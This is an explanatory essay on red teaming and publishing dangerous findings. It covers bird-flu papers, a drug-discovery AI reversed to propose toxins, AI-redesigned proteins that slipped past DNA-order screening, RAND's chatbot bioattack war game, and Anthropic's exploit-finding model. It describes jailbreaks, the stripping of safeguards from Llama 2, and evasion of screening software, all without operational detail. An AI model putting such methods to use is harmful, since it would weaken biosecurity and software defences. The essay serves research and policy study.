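Sinha and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI red teaming should become a specialised part of cyber red teaming. Attackers use the weakest point they can find, whether it lies in the model or in ordinary software. A review they cite, of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, suggests that neither kind of team tests the whole system. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported exploiting conventional software.

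They think AI teams would gain most from two habits of the older field: imitating a specific, realistic attacker and agreeing on written rules of engagement before a test begins. These rules set out what the team may attack and by what means. Exercise control serves the same purpose in a war game. Cyber teams, in turn, would have to learn to test systems that give different answers to the same question.

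Opponents reply that AI systems are fundamentally different from other software, and that adopting cybersecurity's rules now would lock in the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly. Some want separate centres for reporting AI flaws. Majumdar and colleagues admire the experience of cybersecurity teams but complain that cybersecurity had already narrowed red teaming to adversarial attacks, so that it did less to question plans.

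For an agent with access to email and files, Sinha and colleagues have the better argument, because a break-in may combine a flaw in the model with a weak password. Their argument is weaker for a chatbot that demeans an ethnic group, because there may be no intruder and a security engineer has no special ability to judge the harm. Sinha and colleagues partly accept this and would bring in psychologists, sociologists and other specialists for such risks.

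Cybersecurity's disclosure procedures would also need adapting. CAISI found that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while the reverse was not true. A red team that breaks the best-defended model may therefore have an attack that works on several others, and telling only that model's developer would leave the others vulnerable when the details become public.

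## Toxic molecules in 2022 and redesigned proteins in 2025: two ways to publish a dangerous demonstration

A red team that breaks a chatbot can tell the developer, who can usually change something. Researchers who show that a virus could become more dangerous, or that a computer can propose new poisons, may have nobody to tell who can fix the problem. In 2022 the staff of a small drug company were in this position and published an outline of what they had done. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft published a comparable demonstration, but only after secretly helping companies fix the weakness it exposed. A US government panel had struggled with the same problem more than a decade earlier, in a dispute over bird flu research.

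### The bird-flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that can kill people but does not spread easily among them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two groups to study whether it could evolve to spread more easily. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Neither group was red teaming, but their results could help someone make a dangerous strain as well as help health officials recognise one early.

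In October 2011 the two papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that grew out of the anthrax letters of 2001. Its members argued for more than five weeks, in hundreds of emails and over 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had never asked for such a restriction before, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. It could only advise, but the researchers and journals delayed publication, according to WGBH's *Scientific journals plan to publish contentious bird flu research* (2012).

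Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first thought redaction was a "slippery slope", but he changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work. Another member, Michael Osterholm, supported the research but kept reminding his colleagues that they could not take a publication back. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta, so the board could no longer hide the idea and was trying to contain what Bostrom calls a data hazard.

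### Why the board reversed itself

In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a closed meeting on the two studies. Fouchier and Kawaoka explained that their viruses were not necessarily lethal to ferrets, which had not been clear to everyone. The participants, most of them flu researchers, recommended publishing both papers in full. NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

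NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) favoured unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create "a significant and near-term risk", or the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it. The majority thought the revised papers passed this test, because the viruses they described did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The results might also help health officials monitor wild viruses and choose vaccines. If the United States held back information that could protect public health, other countries might stop cooperating with it.

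The six dissenters thought the viruses in Fouchier's paper did spread through the air and appeared as dangerous as the natural strain. They also doubted that health officials could use the findings soon, because wild viruses might evolve along other paths and the surveillance systems of the time were badly equipped to spot a fast-spreading strain before it travelled. Too much attention to the laboratory mutations might even distract people from more important natural ones.

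By then the board could no longer choose redaction, only full publication or none. The director of NIH told members that a system of selective release could not be set up quickly because of export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws. Such a system might also wreck an international agreement on sharing flu samples that had taken years to negotiate. Paul Keim, the acting chair, and several other members said they would have preferred controlled access, so the 12 to 6 vote does not show that most of the board thought full publication was the best policy.

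Osterholm complained that the presentations at the meeting had been one-sided, which the NIH official who directed the board disputed. NIH had paid for both studies, managed the board and funded some of its members' own research. One member, Michael Imperiale, admitted that the risk of offending his funder had crossed his mind, though he said he voted according to his conscience. The NIH official whose institute funded much of this research called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". Even so, the review had the same weakness as Millennium Challenge, because an organization with a stake in the outcome also ran the process.

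Both sides agreed that scientists needed a secure way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate need for them, and NSABB called this urgent. The US government responded to a different complaint, that the review had come too late. During the March meeting, it released a policy requiring its agencies to identify risky projects they fund and monitor them from the start.

### A drug-discovery model in reverse

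Switzerland's Spiez CONVERGENCE conferences examine whether advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. In 2020 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that looks for treatments for rare diseases, was invited to speak there about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. Its staff had never considered the question.

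The company's software proposes molecules and scores them, adding points for a predicted desired effect in the body and subtracting points for predicted toxicity. It then searches for molecules with higher scores. For the conference, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins changed the scoring to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, on a computer several years old, the software produced about 40,000 candidates. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that these included known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent.

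Urbina and Ekins were uneasy about even running the program. They did not use it to narrow the list of molecules, and they made none of them. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist not involved in the work, thought they were right to stop once they had shown that the threat was possible.

A candidate is only a prediction about one property of a molecule. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) points out that such software cannot reliably predict whether a substance can be made at a reasonable cost. Drug companies find that many molecules that look excellent on a computer fail in the laboratory or in patients. A weapon must also meet practical requirements that the software did not assess. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes repeatedly failed to turn theoretical possibilities into practical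 ones. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, was more worried because generating so many candidates quickly could still shorten the work.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, separates two claims that press reports often conflated. The 2022 experiment showed how easily somebody can redirect the software towards harm, but it did not show that any particular new molecule was toxic, because nobody tested one. It also did not measure uplift, as RAND later tried to do for biological attack planning.

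### What the company published and how people reacted

Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. It explained the reversal in general terms and gave the number of candidates but withheld the operational detail. One co-author, Filippa Lentzos, studies science and international security at King's College London. The team had first presented the work to the arms-control specialists at the Swiss conference, and it also briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The people they briefed could write rules or warn others, but none of them could block the misuse with an update.

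King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) lists the commentary's modest recommendations. Developers could let the public use their models through an online interface and share code and data only on request. Anyone who learned that somebody was designing toxic molecules could report it to a hotline. Universities would teach science and computing students about misuse, and researchers would discuss it in grant applications and at conferences.

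Von Csefalvay thought even this went too far. He wrote that anyone in the field already knew that a program built to avoid toxicity could also be used to find toxic molecules, and that states with chemical weapons did not need new ones. He argued that restrictions would therefore hinder honest chemists and do nothing to stop a determined government. He also blamed the commentary for attracting alarmist headlines that might lead to bad regulation. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly thought regulation was premature until someone showed that the technology could readily lead to a weapon.

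His point about need is persuasive for states but less so for small groups, which he treats only briefly. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* distinguishes between ordinary people, states, and small groups with some knowledge and equipment, such as the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. States may be able to rebuild whatever data and models a developer withholds, but small groups may not be able to.

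The claim that everybody already knew is also doubtful. Ekins and his colleagues had spent decades in the field, and they wrote that "the thought had never previously struck us". If the idea was new to them, it was probably new to other developers and to some people with worse intentions, so publishing it was useful as a warning but carried some risk. If von Csefalvay is right that the idea was common knowledge, publishing it did little harm but was also of little use as a warning.

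### The Paraphrase Project

Laboratories that want to produce a protein often order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Many of these companies screen each order with software that compares it to the sequences of known toxins and dangerous viruses. This works well for natural sequences. But AI tools for protein design can propose a different sequence that should fold into much the same shape as the natural protein.

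Eric Horvitz of Microsoft noticed the problem in late 2023 while preparing a case study with colleagues for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. As he recounts in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), a small group at the workshop recognised the weakness as a "zero-day", the computer-security term for a flaw that defenders have had no time to fix. They decided to follow the software practice of coordinated disclosure.

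The red team worked entirely on computers. According to heise online's *Study*, it used an open-source AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page lists among the contributors staff of Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, which sell DNA, and of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software. Working with people who could repair the weakness made the testers less independent than outsiders would have been, but it let the software makers start repairs immediately.

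The partners spent ten months confidentially developing the red-team methods and the patches. The team published its results in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the project began, a much longer wait than Project Zero's 90-day disclosure period. By then the patches were in wide use, according to Microsoft.

### What the patch achieved

Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* calls the unpatched software "inadequate" at detecting the redesigned sequences. After the patch, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous ones, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. "Dangerous" means that a computer model judged the protein likely to keep its harmful function. Nobody had made the proteins to test this, so the 3% that the tools missed may or may not include working toxins.

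*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory study that used harmless proteins as substitutes. The study suggests that the design tools it tested may not be able to change a protein enough for patched software to miss it while keeping the protein working. This is reassuring about those tools, but the result doesn't extend to later ones.

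A detection rate can also flatter a screening tool, since a tool that flagged every order would catch every dangerous one. Wittmann and colleagues therefore used a measure called Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which penalises missed threats and false alarms:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of dangerous sequences that the tool flags, and FN the number it misses. TN is the number of harmless sequences it passes, and FP the number it wrongly flags. A perfect tool has an MCC of 1, and a tool that is always wrong has an MCC of −1. If a tool examines 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sequences, and flags 97 of the dangerous ones and 10 of the harmless ones, its MCC is about 0.87. If it flags 50 of the harmless ones instead, its MCC falls to about 0.53, although its detection rate is still 97%. A company using the second tool would have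 to investigate half of its honest customers, and its staff might begin to ignore the alarms.

In their 2026 study, Wittmann and colleagues tested whether four patched tools would still recognise redesigned sequences when a customer ordered only pieces of them. Two tools did so reliably without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and the other raised too many false alarms, but upgraded versions of both did better. The researchers concluded that patched screening is effective against the design tools in wide use today.

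They do not expect this to last. All four tools still depend on some resemblance to a known sequence, and better design software may one day produce working proteins that have almost none. Screening would then have to predict what a protein does, and no company has such a system ready for use. One of the scientists who commented for the Science Media Centre in 2025 also called this kind of prediction a significant challenge.

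### Managed access through IBBIS

After the software was fixed, the team still had to decide what to publish. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted everything published so that the work could be reproduced, while others feared that the methods and the list of failures would guide an attacker.

The team published the paper and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries to complete software. Researchers who want the material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS may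 release material once it is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation is to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft funded an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

*Science* accepted the arrangement, and Horvitz believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access. The arrangement closely resembles what NSABB had wanted for the bird-flu papers, but it was probably easier to set up, for two reasons. IBBIS is a private body, and freedom-of-information laws mostly apply to governments. Sharing the data was also less urgent, because companies could install the patches without waiting for outside scientists to get it. In 2012, the intended recipients included the health officials who monitored bird flu.

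### Why only one team could wait for a fix

The Microsoft-led team could identify who was able to fix the weakness it had found. A manageable number of companies make screening software and could improve it, and DNA orders have to go through a supplier, which can screen them. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the weakness was closer to a software flaw than to a human habit. However, the fix works only at suppliers that use the patched software, and a customer may find one that does not.

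Urbina and his colleagues' software had worked as designed, so its maker had no fault to correct, and a long embargo would not have given anyone time to install a patch. Other groups had similar programs. Companies that make chemicals to order were the obvious checkpoint, but the commentary described this business as "poorly regulated, with few if any checks" on new toxic agents. By publishing, Urbina and his colleagues could at least tell other developers to restrict access to their models, and they promised to restrict access to their own.

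They could still have stayed silent, or briefed governments and other developers privately. A private briefing would have reached only the developers they knew about, whereas a journal article could reach almost the whole field, including a few people who might misuse it. Their decision to publish seems reasonable on the evidence, since the missing details and the difficulty of making a weapon limited what those people could do. But the benefit is as uncertain as the harm, because nobody has measured how many developers changed their practice as a result.

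Secrecy was risky for the Paraphrase Project too, because anyone with the same open-source tools could have discovered the weakness while suppliers outside the project knew nothing about it. But each supplier was exposed only until it installed the patch, regardless of when the article was published. The extra months of silence gave slower companies time to install it.

### Objections to managed access

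Managed access is expensive. Someone has to check applicants, store the files securely and remain available for decades. Microsoft could afford an endowment, but most university laboratories could not. Negotiating each agreement also takes time, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. A shared institution would spread the cost. IBBIS also manages access to the data from the 2026 study, which suggests that later projects can reuse an existing system.

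A second objection is that the committee deciding who gets access may be biased. A committee that asks for an applicant's affiliation may trust a famous university more readily than an independent researcher or a laboratory in a poor country. During the bird-flu dispute, officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, took "redaction" to mean a plan to withhold information from them. IBBIS also has ties to the work it guards, since one of its staff was a co-author and Microsoft funds the scheme. An outside committee is still better than leaving the decision to the authors, who might prefer not to hear from critics. IBBIS could reassure applicants by publishing how many requests it refuses and why.

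Restrictions also limit replication. A scientist who finds an error in the restricted data may be unable to show the evidence without breaking the confidentiality agreement. Horvitz replies that approved researchers can repeat and extend the work, which is more than they could do if the team had kept the data secret. The 2026 study extended the work, but it was carried out by largely the same team, so it does not show that the system works for outsiders.

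Some critics doubt that the restrictions would stop skilled attackers. The Microsoft-led team used an open-source AI, so a skilled attacker could generate new variants without asking IBBIS for the old ones. The restricted files would save such a person time, and would be more useful to someone with less skill. This is one argument for controlling the tools as well as the results. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, proposes such controls. According to the summary in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the conditions of access would depend on how risky each tool is. The scheme would do little about tools that people have already downloaded.

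Stricter rules could also cause harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that a related proposal in *Science*, to sort biological data into security levels, might have restricted much of the early research on the COVID-19 virus, which scientists needed to develop vaccines and treatments. The IBBIS rules allow the release of data when the danger has passed, but in a pandemic scientists need the data while the danger is greatest. A system for such data would need to approve thousands of researchers within days, and NIH could not arrange even a small version quickly in 2012.

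## RAND's simulated biological attack planning: a war game with a control group

The toxic-molecule experiment of 2022 showed that software could propose poisons, but not how much it would help someone who wanted one. In 2023 the same question arose about chatbots and biological weapons, and researchers at MIT published two alarming demonstrations. RAND, which had simulated Cold War crises in the 1960s, then organised a war game in which some attackers had a chatbot and others did not.

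### Two demonstrations without a baseline

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the first demonstration, a one-hour classroom exercise. ("Dual-use" means useful for both good and harm.) Three groups of three or four people with no advanced scientific training asked several chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots seldom refused, and they suggested viruses, pointed to published laboratory methods and gave advice on getting materials. Soice and colleagues concluded that as soon as scientists credibly identified pandemic viruses, chatbots would make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

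They acknowledged that the exercise was qualitative and lacked detailed records. A bigger problem is that every group had chatbots and could also use search engines on their own devices, so it's unclear how much the students could have found with a search engine alone. The students had also heard experts discuss biological risks, and probably knew better than most beginners what to ask.

The second was a hackathon with 17 participants, reported by Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. It used two versions of Meta's Llama 2, then the largest open-weight model. One had Meta's safeguards, and outside developers had retrained the other to remove them. Participants spent one to three hours posing as terrorists who stated their aims openly. The original model almost always refused to help, while the altered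 one nearly always tried. Nobody obtained all the information needed to acquire the target virus, though one person came very close.

The hackathon's comparison showed that Meta's safeguards mattered and that someone could remove them for about $200, from a model that had cost millions of dollars to train. It could not show whether participants did better than they would have with the internet alone. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and said they did not claim the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argued that a chatbot saves people the work of finding and understanding it, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. That is plausible, but saving effort is also a form of uplift, and a control group could have measured it.

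Critics soon objected to the lack of controls. *Propaganda or Science*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, examined every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that called for a ban on powerful open-source models. The best evidence came from statements by Anthropic, based on data that outsiders could not see. The rest depended on one "experiment" without a control group. A commenter agreed that the existing papers needed controlled experiments, but thought the post sometimes understated the case for risk.

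In an online discussion, the hackathon's organisers agreed that, without a comparison group that could use only Google, their results did not show that current open-source models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. They stood by their warning about more capable future models, which experiments on Llama 2 could not confirm or refute.

### How RAND ran the game

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which 45 researchers from RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific worked in 15 teams of three, called cells. Each cell played a group planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios, which involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Cells had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours of work per person, to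 write a plan that fitted their scenario's aims and resources.

Twelve cells formed the main experiment. RAND suggested that each include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and language model A, and one had the internet and language model B. RAND assigned the cells at random. It did not name the models, which both dated from summer 2023. No cell could use the dark web, printed material or sources in other languages, so the internet-only cells had somewhat less to draw on than a real group could have.

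The cells had the free play that Van Riper had been promised in 2002, and no blue team opposed them. Nobody could carry out the plans, so expert scores replaced a simulated battle. Four specialists in biology and four in security each scored every plan alone, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), then met for two days. For each plan, the lowest scorer spoke first and the highest scorer second, and everyone submitted a final score after a discussion. Half of the judges came from RAND and Gryphon, so the panel was only partly independent.

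RAND combined the two kinds of score into one measure:

Viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula, a geometric mean, penalises a plan that has one very weak part. A plan that scores 3 on both counts has a viability of 3. One that scores 5 and 1 has the same ordinary average but a viability of only 2.2.

### What the scores showed

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
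|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Cells with a model averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points below the internet-only cells. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan reached 7, the lowest score RAND called satisfactory.

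Transcripts and interviews suggest that the models helped so little partly because Model A refused many detailed questions, which sent its users back to Google. Model B refused less often, but its users had to check its answers. The result therefore reflects the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. Unlike the hackathon, RAND did not test a model with its safeguards removed.

Three more cells, all with a language model, worked on the third scenario. Two had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last. The other cell consisted of people skilled at jailbreaking. RAND added it partway through the experiment, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Changing an exercise midway can ruin it, as Millennium Challenge showed, but this change did not affect the main comparison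 because RAND left all three cells out of it.

The jailbreakers' plan scored highest, at 5.24. However, only four experts scored it, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the plan's quality mainly to diligent reading of published research, with little help from the model. They concluded that who was in a cell probably mattered more than whether it had a model.

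### What a small sample can rule out

Model A appeared to improve the plan by 0.79 points in the second scenario and worsen it by 1.20 points in the third, so RAND would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which one it ran alone. With just four internet-only cells, one unusual cell, such as the one that spent the first page of its plan disputing its scenario's premise, could also shift the average considerably.

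Mouton and colleagues estimated that their sample could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. The published figures also allow a rough calculation of which effects the experiment left open. Dividing the difference of 0.22 by its t-value of 0.49 gives a standard error of about 0.45, and a 95% interval of:

−0.22 ± (2.23 × 0.45), or roughly −1.2 to +0.8

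So the data are compatible with the models having made plans much worse, or having raised the average from 3.5 to about 4.3. A very large benefit is unlikely, but a moderate one is possible.

RAND's main conclusion was that planning a biological attack lay beyond the "capability frontier" of the models of 2023. The comparison alone cannot establish that. The transcripts give it some support, because Mouton and colleagues found no reply that gave a cell a meaningful advantage. The low scores are weaker support, since the internet-only plans were poor too. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", a caveat that is easily lost when people summarise the study as "no effect".

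Organisers can get a larger sample by asking a narrower question. Walsh compares RAND's study with an OpenAI experiment that used a single scenario, which made it practical for one or two people to evaluate 100 responses. But results from one scenario may not apply to others. RAND's more varied plans provided broader evidence, but the study needed a panel of experts to judge 15 of them.

### A trial in a real laboratory

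RAND tested only planning. A person with a good plan may still fail in the laboratory, where much depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory performance with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

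The 153 participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 had the internet without AI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous questions, were off, so refusals were less likely than in RAND's game to hide what the models could do. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

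The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio U, the AI group's completion rate divided by the other group's, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is wide because only nine people completed all three tasks.

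Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and chose the size of the trial accordingly. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. Although the trial was the largest public one of its kind, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at the rates that actually occurred.

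In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, 79.7% to 62.5%, and was significant. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive, so this result is only suggestive. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

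After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30% of novices could do a task unaided, the estimate implies that about 43% could do it with AI, with an interval from 22% to 79%. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. These are the best available estimates for novices in a laboratory, but they apply to single tasks, not to making a weapon. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and nobody had to use the product of one task in the next.

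Studies done entirely on computers have had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models substantially raised novices' performance, often to the level of experts or beyond. Hong and colleagues suggest that manual skills explain part of the gap, and participants in both of their groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But manual skills can't explain all of it, because the models were particularly unhelpful in the DNA task, where they often got sequences and materials wrong, and that part of the work is done on a computer. Novices may not have known how to ask for what they needed or how to recognise a wrong answer.

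### What developers mean by a biological threshold

AI companies decide how strictly to protect a model partly by asking whether it has reached a threshold of dangerous capability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches one such threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic has used a similar threshold, which concerns help to people with a basic technical education. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 that August. In February 2026 both companies kept these precautions for their new models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

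The AI group in the laboratory trial could use Claude Opus 4 throughout and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The trial found no significant difference, but this does not show that the companies were too cautious in saying they could not rule out uplift, because both statements are consistent with the same uncertainty. Hong and colleagues note that nobody has agreed how much uplift counts as meaningful. Their estimate would probably exclude a threefold improvement at a typical task, but it would not exclude a twofold one.

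Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models and people's skill in using them are both improving. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models released in 2026. Slowness is a persistent problem with such trials. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and by then the developers had released newer models.

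A trial with novices is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the real risk depends on whom these tools help most. It quotes Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who expects people to send biological questions to AI agents that run specialised software and explain the results in plain language. Neither RAND nor Hong and colleagues tested agents like these.

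### Is a null result safer to publish?

RAND published its scores but withheld the attack plans, the names of the models and the wording of the jailbreaks. It printed excerpts from some of the most worrying replies because it judged that they contained nothing that wasn't already available online. Leaving out the models' names protected the companies more than the public, since customers could not find out which model had the weaker safeguards.

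The MIT researchers made different choices about what to publish. Soice and colleagues named the viruses that the chatbots had suggested, reasoning that the accessible ones would probably not cause a pandemic even if released. Gopal and colleagues blacked out the key steps in their chart and withheld the transcripts, but researchers with a legitimate interest could request them. This arrangement was a simpler form of the managed access that IBBIS later provided for the redesigned proteins.

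Hong and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using harmless materials and tasks that did not connect into a usable whole, so they could publish their analysis code and criteria for success. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and approved it. Two of the funders had seats on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies would presumably welcome a reassuring result. The trial's public registration gives some protection against that influence, because it committed Hong and colleagues to a main measure before the work began.

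A positive result is riskier in that it shows would-be attackers that a chatbot is worth trying, which makes it an attention hazard, and its details may show which model to use and for what. A null result doesn't encourage attackers in this way, but it can still contain useful details, such as where participants got stuck or what helped them more than the model did. For example, RAND's report describes the academic literature as a more reliable source than the models. Reviewers therefore need to check the details of a null result just as carefully.

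A null result can also do harm by reassuring people for too long. RAND's finding applied to two models from 2023, and Mouton and colleagues said they did not know how far those models were from being useful. Anyone who cites it as evidence about 2026 models is making a claim the study did not test.

Keeping null results private would cause a different problem. Suppose that 20 laboratories each test a model that gives no help at all, using the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. On average, one of them will find a significant benefit by chance. If only that laboratory publishes, the only public study will be wrong. The press already favours alarming claims, as Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) observed when they collected headlines about chatbots and bioweapons, including one that called bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy" with ChatGPT. Null results need more help to spread.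 *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shared the study partly to correct the record, since its writer had probably passed on the earlier claims in a newsletter and in private conversations.

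## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: announcing a capability while withholding the model

RAND published its scores but not the names of the chatbots it had tested. Anthropic, by contrast, named its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and described how well it could attack software, but refused to release it to the public. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-2, but this time the danger lay in software flaws, which defenders could use the delay to fix.

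### What Anthropic claimed

To break into a program, an attacker finds a flaw and then writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw to crash the program, steal data or take control. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that AI models could now do both better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

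Anthropic described three examples that already had patches. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, the unusually careful project that Ozment and Schechter had studied. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

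The accompanying technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), was more measured in places, conceding that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit. Its most striking evidence came from a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The post also reported that engineers with no security training had asked the model for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning. This anecdote implies that the model gives novices uplift, but there was no control group.

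Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attributed its hacking skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which implied that other developers' models would soon have it too. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) explained that the model's skill at building complete attacks had worried Anthropic more than its skill at finding flaws.

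### Who could use the model

Project Glasswing gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model. Like IBBIS, Anthropic used managed access, but for a tool rather than data.

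At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that in May Anthropic let them share flaws and tools with outsiders at their own discretion, provided they followed responsible disclosure standards. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Sharing the model carried the same risk of a leak as sharing GPT-2 had. By late April 2026, somebody had reportedly gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor. According to the consultancy SingerLewak's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026), Anthropic had not named the vendor or said whether any of the model's outputs had leaked.

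### Proving a finding without revealing it

At launch, more than 99% of the flaws had no patch, so Anthropic could not describe them safely. It planned to have outside security firms reproduce each serious finding before anyone reported it to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Its embargo was the usual 90 days, with about 45 more after a patch so users could install it.

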